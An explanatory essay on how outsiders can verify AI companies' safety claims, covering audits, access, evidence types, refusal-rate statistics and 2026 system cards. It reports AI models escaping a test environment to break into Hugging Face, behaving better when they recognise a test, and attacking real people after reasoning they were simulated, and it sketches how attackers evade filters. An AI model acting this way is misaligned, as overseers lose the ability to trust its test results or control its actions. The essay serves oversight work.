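# Checking from outside whether AI companies' claims about harm mitigation are true

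## What a company claims when it says a risk is mitigated, and who can check

Companies that build general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their models for dangerous behaviour, take measures against it, and tell the public that the measures work. A mitigation claim is a company's statement that it has lowered the chance or severity of a named harm. The measure behind the claim is called a safeguard. For example, a company may train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers with a second program, ban users who break its rules, or cut a test system off from the internet. Users, governments and business customers act on these claims, but most of the evidence for them is in the company's own records.

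A typical company announcement might read, "Our assistant now blocks requests for help with making chemical weapons." That sentence contains five claims, and the later ones can be false even when the earlier ones are true.

1. The safeguard exists. Engineers have built a filter that looks for such requests, and it is more than a line in a plan.
2. It is switched on. Staff can turn a filter off for a test or during a fault, and forget to turn it back on.
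3. It works at a stated rate. "Blocks" might mean 99 requests in 100, or 80. The rate also depends on who is asking, since a blunt question is much easier to catch than one that a patient attacker has disguised as homework or split across ten conversations.
4. It covers every product and every internal use. The same model may run in a phone app, in a programming interface (API) that other businesses build on, in a special version for selected customers, and on the computers of the company's own staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, point out that a developer may keep a dangerous system in-house or give certain customers one with fewer guardrails. Tests of the public product reveal little about either.
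5. It still works after updates. Companies keep changing the model and the software around it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Suppose a sceptical customer types fifty such requests into the app and the assistant refuses them all. This is decent evidence that some safeguard was active in the app at that time. But fifty refusals in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6% for requests of the same kind, at the usual 95% confidence level. The customer also cannot tell whether the filter or the model's training blocked the requests, what the API would have returned, or what will happen after the next release.

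### The documents in which companies make their claims

Companies make mitigation claims in blog posts and interviews, but the technical ones mostly appear in longer documents. With a new model, a company usually publishes a system card describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which risks the company tracks and which safeguards it commits to at each level of risk, so that outsiders can later ask whether it kept its word. These policies can include little outside checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores them, gave one company 10% for third-party testing of safeguards because the company mentioned external experts only as a supplement to its own security teams and gave no detail of their methods.

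In a risk report, a company argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic's August 2026 report has a public and a private version. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, saw the private version and reviewed the section on AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but doubted one step in the argument because it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

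### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field often use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" interchangeably, which makes modest checks sound thorough. Brundage and colleagues define them more strictly. Evaluation, the broadest term, is any activity that measures or analyses what an AI system does or how the organisation behind it works. Verification is finding out whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how effective a mitigation is. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, to assure others that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. For frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors who both verify and evaluate, and who see non-public information.

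In the case of the chemical-weapons filter, a university group that sends 1,000 requests to the public chatbot and counts the refusals has done an evaluation. If the company has published a refusal rate of 98% and the group reruns the company's test with the same requests and the same version of the model, it has verified a claim about the rate, but it still knows nothing about the copies used inside the company. An auditor would read the filter's logs to see whether it ran all year, ask which versions of the model run without it, interview the engineers, and compare the answers with the company's safety framework and with the law. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that this full kind of auditing did not yet exist, although they counted one METR review among the first to reach the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit's findings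 deserve.

A claim must also be specific for checking it to be useful. If a company claims only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system", a checker can confirm it and the public is no better off. Brundage and colleagues, who give this example, propose auditing companies against outside standards and industry practice as well as against their own claims. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this is possible yet for the gravest risk, that people lose control of AI systems. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about that risk are too high-level and imprecise to prove or disprove, and that people don't yet share the understanding needed to set standards. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can form their own view and judge whether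 the investigators are competent.

Her objection seems right for loss of control, where the methods of measurement are in dispute. It has less force against a claim like the one about the filter. A stated refusal rate on a specified set of requests is precise enough to check, and so is a statement that a test machine had no internet connection.

### Who the outsiders are, and what they can get

Users, journalists and academics mostly start with access that anyone can buy. A subscription lets them question the chatbot, and an API account lets them send thousands of questions automatically. If the results look bad, they can ask the company for an explanation, but it doesn't have to give one. Journalists also have sources, and a leaked document can establish whether a safeguard exists or was on, which is hard to do by testing a product. Academics have one legal route in the European Union, where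 the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers approved by a regulator obtain non-public data from large online platforms.

Non-profit evaluators ask for more access, and sometimes they get it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists three forms of outside work: independent evaluations of particular risks, reviews of the company's own methods, and probing by subject experts, who also comment on the safeguards. Private contracts usually set the terms. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and seldom assessed mitigations, because most of the work went into measuring what models can do. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that researchers often share a single connection with other testers, with a cap on usage, and in some cases have days instead of weeks before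 a release.

Access has widened for a few evaluators since then. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI has promised something similar, though its pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even the best-placed evaluators depend on a company's goodwill, and some depend on its money. Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It has also formed a partnership with the consultancy Accenture in which each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they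 should report. Voluntary testing still has value. Brundage and colleagues record that the British and American government institutes that test models before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed.

Insurers, investors and large business customers cannot force a company to open its records, but because the company wants their money, they can make an audit a condition of the deal. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, described this approach in an interview with Kahn for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). For example, an insurer might refuse to cover a bank that runs key processes on an unaudited model. Brundage founded an institute, AVERI, to promote such audits, and one of its donors is a specialist AI insurer, so this is an advocate's forecast. Some insurers have so far simply excluded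 harms from AI from their coverage, which protects them but produces no evidence about whether AI companies' claims are true.

The remaining checkers are regulators and courts, which can compel companies to cooperate. A regulator has only the powers that a statute gives it, and in January 2026 the United States had no federal AI regulation. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Brundage told Kahn. In the EU, by contrast, the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. Legal coverage also varies by harm. Brundage and colleagues compared legal texts with a list of risks and found that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, address misuse at least in part but omit the group of harms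 that includes emotional dependence on chatbots and the facilitation of self-harm. Those two laws are therefore less useful for checking a company's claim about suicidal users than for checking one about weapons.

A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify, which can uncover more than an evaluator's contract allows. But somebody has to sue first, usually after the harm has happened. The order covers only what is relevant to that case, and the judge may keep the documents from the public.

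### Why companies withhold evidence

Companies give several reasons for keeping safety evidence private, and each has something to it.

Misuse is the most obvious risk of disclosure. A transcript that shows how a tester got past a chemical-weapons filter also shows others how to do it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that full transcripts would help evaluators catch faulty methods and misleading results, but might also reveal hazardous information. It suggests removing sensitive details not central to the result, limiting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements.

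Trade secrets are the second reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that protecting intellectual property sometimes requires limits on disclosure, but it also notes that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are safeguarded, especially those that companies use internally. The third reason is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and emotional distress, and no company should publish those conversations to prove that it handled them well. Companies have less incentive to publicize the last reason, legal exposure. A written record that a safeguard failed, and that managers knew, can be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

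A company with something to hide can cite legal exposure, misuse or privacy as a reason to withhold evidence. Legal exposure is the most useful of these to the company, because it becomes a stronger reason as the evidence gets worse. The same is somewhat true of misuse, since an attacker gains more from learning that a filter misses a third of dangerous requests than from learning that it misses almost none. But the risk of misuse justifies withholding the attacks themselves much more than it justifies withholding the overall failure rate. Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations but a poor reason to withhold totals.

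Claims of trade secrecy are the hardest to judge from outside, as a case from November 2026 illustrates. After METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company used its contractual right to remove information before publication and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. That may well be true, but a reader of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has no means of checking it. METR does state that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it describes every redaction that mattered to those conclusions.

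*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends a similar notice for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A developer may keep its security settings and test materials private, but it should state that the extra evidence exists, explain its part in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Reviewers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement can read attack transcripts and training details without passing them on, so a company that refuses even this has fewer innocent reasons for refusing, though it may still be concerned about cost or leaks.

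### How other industries handle the same problem

A bank's books are at least as sensitive as a model's training records, yet outside auditors read them every year. They verify specific statements, examine the internal controls that produced them, and publish a conclusion without publishing the ledgers. This arrangement has failed badly at times. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also note that the public tends to believe an audit rules out fraud, though auditors promise less than that.

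Product testing mixes outside checks with self-declaration. In the EU, a manufacturer may itself declare that a product meets the rules, but it must test against common standards, keep detailed technical files and accept legal responsibility if the product is unsafe. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must review the design and run tests. Aviation shows the risk of expanding self-certification. By the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the American regulator had delegated so much that Boeing self-certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

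Parts of this would be familiar to AI companies, which already show confidential material to financial auditors and to the security firms they hire to break into their networks. The standard would be harder to copy. In the interview with Kahn, Brundage gave the example of a vacuum cleaner whose battery an independent laboratory has tested to check that it will not catch fire. The laboratory has an agreed test for that, and the battery does not change after the sale.

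## What evidence outsiders could ask for, and how much it would prove

An outsider could ask the company with the chemical-weapons filter for nine kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest: a bare statement, a summary figure, the method behind the figure, the test questions with their graded answers, access to the model, access with the safeguards switched on and off, logs of real use, internal records and interviews with staff, and continuous monitoring. The order is only rough because the five parts of a mitigation claim (the safeguard exists, is on, works at a stated rate, covers every product and still works after updates) need different evidence. For example, an email from an engineer may settle whether the filter was on in March, which testing in June cannot do.

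### Statements and summary figures

A bare statement, such as "we have strengthened our protections", doesn't test any of the five parts. It puts the company on record, which matters if a customer or a court later asks what it promised. It can also be true but misleading, for example if the company strengthened protections in its app but not its API.

A summary figure usually describes a change in the rate of harm. Suppose a company announces that it has cut the rate of bad answers to suicidal users by 70%. If the assistant used to answer badly in 10% of relevant conversations, it now does so in 3%, or 30,000 in every million. If the rate was 0.1% to begin with, the same cut would leave 300 in every million. To calculate how many bad answers remain, an outsider needs to know the rate before or after the change, the number of relevant conversations, and what the company counted as relevant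 and as bad. The calculation also assumes that the company measured both periods the same way.

When use is growing, the rate of bad answers can fall sharply while their number barely changes. If the rate fell from 10% to 3% while relevant conversations rose from 1 million to 3.3 million, the number of bad answers would fall only from 100,000 to 99,000. OpenAI has published percentage reductions of this kind for ChatGPT's answers to users in distress, so it is worth looking for the number of conversations behind them.

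### Methods, test questions and graded answers

A description of the method lets an outsider judge whether the figure means what it appears to mean. It should name the model version, the safeguards in use, the source of the questions and the grading rule. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, gives examples of faults a careful reader might find. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may instead measure general knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles. But the Forum concedes that reading the method cannot reveal mistakes staff made when they ran the test.

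An outsider who has the questions and graded answers can catch some grading mistakes. For example, a reviewer might find a reply that opened with a refusal but then gave the harmful instructions anyway, which a hurried grader had marked as safe. The company may still have run five sets of questions and published only the one with the best result. The answers also come from one version of one product, so they are weak evidence about other versions and products.

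Suppose the published set has 300 requests and the filter blocked all of them. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of it blocking all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives this upper limit, a shortcut called the rule of three. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives a real example from OpenAI, in which a sample of 100,000 conversations had a 95% chance of including at least one case of any behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003%. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

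The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the requests that matter, and that the grader misses nothing. If the 300 requests are 30 scenarios, each reworded ten times, and the rewordings tend to pass or fail together, the company has closer to 30 independent tests and the limit rises to nearly 10%. An outsider therefore needs to know how the company chose and graded the requests, how many there were, and how many failed.

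### Access to the model, with and without its safeguards

Outsiders with access to the model can ask it their own questions and repeat them after each update. This tests the claimed rate and gives some evidence that a safeguard is on and stays on. But the finding applies only to the version they tested. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for judging a company's other systems by the one tested.

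An outsider needs more than an account to reproduce the company's own figure. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a tester may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often hard to get. Results can also shift with small changes in wording or in "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it may come from an honest difference in set-up.

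Testers who have access to the model with its filter on and off can separate the filter's effect from that of the model's training. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 dangerous requests to the model without the filter, and it refuses 970. With the filter on, 990 go unanswered, so the filter has stopped 20 of the 30 requests that got past the training. This shows that the filter has some effect and how much would get through if it were off. The test can still mislead if the company gives testers a different set-up from the one its customers use. Brundage and colleagues point out that, even with the same underlying model, the risk can change materially if the company loosens a filter threshold, adds a tool or changes which model handles which users' questions. They call this configuration drift.

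For a safeguard against deliberate misuse, the tester should also consider how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose each request has a 1% chance of getting past the filter. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Real attackers may do better because they learn from their failures, but repeating a request is useless if the filter always treats the same wording the same way. To calculate this chance, an outsider needs to know the failure rate per attempt against determined attackers and how many attempts a user gets before the company closes the account. Closing it after ten attempts would cut the 63% to just under 10%, but an attacker could get back to 63% by opening ten accounts.

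The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long it takes to break their safeguards. The government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. For this kind of safeguard, the time needed to break it seems a more useful measure than the refusal rate on a fixed list of questions.

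### Logs of real use

Logs can show whether a safeguard was on all year in every product that kept logs, and how it performed with real users. OpenAI's researchers rate this evidence highly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had a newer model write a replacement. Another model graded the replacements, and the researchers used the failure rates to forecast how the newer model would behave after release.

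For kinds of banned content whose rate later changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. Forecasts based on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before got it right in 7 of 13. The method also predicted that one model would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator, but it underestimated the rate by a factor of 21. Rare failures are a more basic problem. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a sample of one million.

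Outsiders generally cannot get these logs, because users' conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. For six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model works with tools on longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. An outsider could therefore use the public data to check a claim about ordinary chats, but should not rely on it for a claim about agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). Sheahan and Carroll could validate their method only because they had OpenAI's private data for comparison.

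No one can read millions of conversations, so the company searches its logs with an automatic detector, and the results can mislead. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and the detector catches 90% of those but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, 1,000 contain the behaviour and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000, so only 900 of its 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

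A count of alarms is therefore a poor measure of a safeguard. If the company halved the bad behaviour, its alarms would fall by only about 4%, and a small change to the detector could cut them by more even if the behaviour stayed the same. To interpret the count, an outsider would need to know the detector's two error rates and roughly how common the behaviour is, and would have to assume that the error rates hold in real use. Alternatively, the company could let a reviewer check random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations by hand.

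AISI did something similar with a detector for cheating in its own tests. It revised the detector several times to reduce false alarms and tried it on cheating that people had found, but still treats the detector's counts as lower bounds. Searches can also miss whole sets of files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after an earlier search missed some transcripts, the company scanned 481 million, flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, and found no serious incident beyond the four it already knew about.

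### Records, staff and continuous monitoring

Internal records, such as release checklists, incident reports and minutes of decisions, are the best evidence of where a safeguard applies, especially inside the company, and of whether anyone switched it off. But they may describe the procedure staff were supposed to follow rather than what they did. An auditor who reads that a safety team must approve each release still has to ask the team whether it ever refused one, and what happened then.

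Companies can also give auditors too many documents to use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Interviews can be unreliable too, because managers may choose who speaks and employees may fear for their jobs. Accounts from engineers interviewed separately are strong evidence if they agree with each other and with the logs.

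The last part of the claim is that the safeguard still works after updates, and only continuous monitoring can check this as the updates happen. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching how often something is checked to how quickly it changes. An auditor might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, look again after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor the API's behaviour and settings continuously. Continuous monitoring can also mislead, because the software covers only the systems that the company has connected to it.

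### Models that recognise a test

All tests of a model rely on the assumption that it behaves the same way in the test as in use, which has become harder to defend. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In each group of conventional tests, it classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clue was often as obvious as an exam-style question. It classified 5.12% of the conversations simulated from real use as tests, close to the rate for real ones, which is a good argument for building tests this way.

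A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task. In its reasoning before answering, GPT-5.2 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment in 26.8% of runs of one set of tests for scheming, and in 0.018% of real conversations. But a model may also notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, reports that AISI found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, while the share of interactions in which it disclosed this fell from 11% to 2.3%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

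Awareness of being tested matters for a mitigation claim if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. When the experimenter added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work with one changed line, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a company could report a large drop in cheating that would not occur when customers use the model.

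*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In this OpenAI study, all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and naming the wrong purpose pushed the results the other way. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the added line mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark. Because the bias can go either way, an outsider cannot simply discount every good result by a fixed amount.

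Companies could report how much a model's behavior changes when it is aware of being tested. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's judge model found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Outsiders could reasonably ask for results from the same task with and without a line announcing the test. peralice's experiment shows that this is not technically difficult, although it can be expensive.

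Testers may also have to hide who they are. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that some models behave differently when they recognise the user as an AI researcher or a member of certain AI organisations. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, could be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests from these users. Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on the study, told Krywko that the effects were small on average, and that newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised anyone. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a related decline in several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system.

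Chiodo's remedy is to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of use don't let anyone anticipate new problems. The two points seem right, so an outsider would want both realistic samples and tests designed to provoke rare failures.

A failure in a test deserves more weight than a pass. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined a test in which an Anthropic model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it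 is in a simulation.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much of this evidence the auditors had, and Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. An audit can have a high level and still reach a finding that is bad for the company. The estimates of cost and readiness date from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors may still take on trust | Estimated cost and readiness |
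|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. API access to several versions of a system, with some filters on or off, and a little internal information about it | Most of the company's statements, including that practice matches the documents and that no relevant system is missing | $300,000–$600,000. Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the internals of key systems, the ability to remove all safeguards, samples of logs, decision records, interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more. Early to mid-2026, with investment |
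| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, relevant staff and records, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year. Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year. Possibly late 2027 |

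An AAL-1 audit of the chemical-weapons filter could find that the filter existed, worked in the tested version and had no glaring faults. An AAL-2 audit would also rerun some of the company's own tests, which could expose a company that had published only its best results. The auditors would use statistical signatures of the model's output to check that the model they tested was the one customers were using. Even so, Brundage and colleagues expect both levels to catch mistakes and carelessness more reliably than fraud. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

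The two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are meant for a company that might lie. To rule out a secret training run, for example, AAL-3 auditors would have to account for how the company used its computing power, with cryptographic records to back this up. AAL-4 would also require hardware that can prove what it has been running and the destruction of sample chips to check for tampering. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult technically today, and AAL-4 as infeasible. Some of the tools exist only as pilots. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, but only on small models and not in real use.

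The obstacles are also organisational. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay, and an oversight body would inspect the audit. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for the industry. They based the dates in the table on the assumption that significant investment begins soon, and they describe the costs as loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain work from the scheme. The scale is still useful to readers with no interest in buying an audit, because auditors who use it must state what they did not check.

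### A narrower role for assessors, and doubts about their pace

The Frontier Model Forum describes a more limited role for outside assessments, which it says "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes. An assessor may confirm the company's work by repeating tests or reviewing its reasoning, or may probe the model by different methods. The Forum also includes outside experts who design a specialised test for the company or help when its own staff are busy. That last kind of help may make a model safer, but it need not involve checking any claim. When a company writes that third parties assessed its safeguards, readers need to know which of these jobs they did.

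Most of this work would fit within AAL-1 and parts of AAL-2. The larger difference is over who decides how assessments are done. In the Forum's description, developers engage assessors at the times and depths the developers expect to be most useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The Forum's report should not be read as an argument against auditing whole companies, because it excludes broader auditing and legal compliance from its scope and describes members' practices without presenting them as standards.

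Some people who favour outside checks doubt that auditors can do the larger job. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match each role in the development team, or nobody can audit that role. Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, both worry about auditors who sit beside the company's staff, an arrangement Edwards called "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". That worry is in tension with Chiodo's view that auditors need access to people above all. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for anyone who moves between the industry and auditing, which would do more to limit the influence of job offers than that of friendships.

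Chiodo also thinks a company that reserves a right to redact has already lost the argument on safety. That seems too strong as a general rule. Anthropic held a veto over METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but made no redactions.

Speed may be the hardest problem. An AAL-1 audit takes at least a few weeks, and by then the company may have changed the filter being audited. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state its conditions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. An auditor might certify a refusal rate for one version of the model, with a named filter at a stated threshold, and withdraw the certificate if any of these changed. This would work only if the company promptly reported every such change, and at AAL-1 the auditor would mostly have to trust that it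 had.

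## System cards: what companies publish about their own safeguards

Most of what the public knows about the safeguards on a new AI model comes from its system card, which the model's developer writes. Anthropic's cards can run to more than 200 pages, and the company also publishes separate risk reports. Google publishes short documents that it calls model cards and puts fuller results in separate safety reports. One of these cards, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), opens with a promise of essential information on "known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance".

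A long system card can still be hard to check. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, proposes that an outside reader should be able to trace a behaviour the company measured to a claim about safety, then to the safeguard that is supposed to explain the result, and finally to the risk that remains. Where a step is missing, the reader has to rely on the company's judgement, even if the rest of the document is candid.

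### Three claims from the second half of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and Astra in 0%.

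The announcement does not include the number of cases behind that 0%. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 independent cases would rule out failure rates above about 3%, and no failures in 1,000 would rule out rates above about 0.3%. If Astra faced 10,000 such tasks a day, it could still overstep about 300 times a day given the first result, or 30 times given the second.

The comparison also leaves unclear whether Astra ran with its safeguards on. Before the release, OpenAI described several protections for Astra, including training it to respect safety restrictions and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. If Astra, like Sol, ran without a monitor, the improvement came from the model itself and might carry over to places where the company runs it unmonitored. If only Astra had a monitor, the comparison reflects both the change of model and the added monitor, and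 the monitor may account for most of the improvement.

Astra may also have been trained on situations like those in its "honeypot" evaluation, which offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave. A model trained this way may behave well only in similar situations. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. According to the change log, the revision clarifies which alignment evaluations OpenAI constructed after training, and how the honeypot evaluation (apparently the one behind the 0%) relates to the training and to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". That caveat seems right, but someone who read only the sentence in the announcement would not have seen it.

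Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos 5.1 at work and reports in the model's September 2026 card that certain unwanted actions occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (a completion is a single output from the model). It says these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. It also reports finding no overtly malicious actions and no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

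Evidence from real work partly avoids the problem of models that recognise a test. But a rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 1,000 such actions in 10 million monitored completions. To interpret the figure, a reader needs to know how many completions Anthropic monitored, what share of all use they represent, and how often the monitor misses something. The rate is also per completion, and an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one long task. At 0.01% per completion, a task with 500 completions would have about a 5% chance of including at least one unwanted action, if such actions occur independently. They probably cluster in a few difficult tasks, which would make the share of affected tasks smaller.

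Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about eight pages on safeguards against misuse, with the evidence divided into two parts. One part is about coverage, with separate sections on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is about robustness to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions. Google evaluates both how severe a jailbreak is and how well the safeguards resist it. Dividing the evidence this way makes sense because a good result on coverage is weak evidence of robustness.

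Google's report has headings for independent external testing under weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, all within its assessment of misuse risk. The part on safeguards has no such heading. Outsiders may have tested the safeguards anyway, but the layout is consistent with Brundage and colleagues' finding that outside evaluators seldom assess mitigations.

The table sets out what a reader can learn from each claim, and what to look for next.

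| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model stays within its authorised target | Certain unwanted actions are rare | Google has evaluated its misuse safeguards for coverage and robustness |
| Figure | 0%, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Separate assessments for hacking and for weapons |
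| Test set | Difficult or impossible tasks | Outputs that Anthropic monitored | Coverage evaluations and jailbreak tests |
| Safeguards on? | Off for Sol, unstated for Astra | Monitoring on, others unstated | On, since they are what Google is testing |
| Who graded? | OpenAI built the test; grader unstated | Anthropic's monitoring | Google, by its own method |
| What the claim alone leaves open | Number of cases, and whether training or monitoring produced the result | Number of completions, share of use monitored, and the monitor's error rate | What counts as a severe jailbreak, and whether outsiders repeated the tests |

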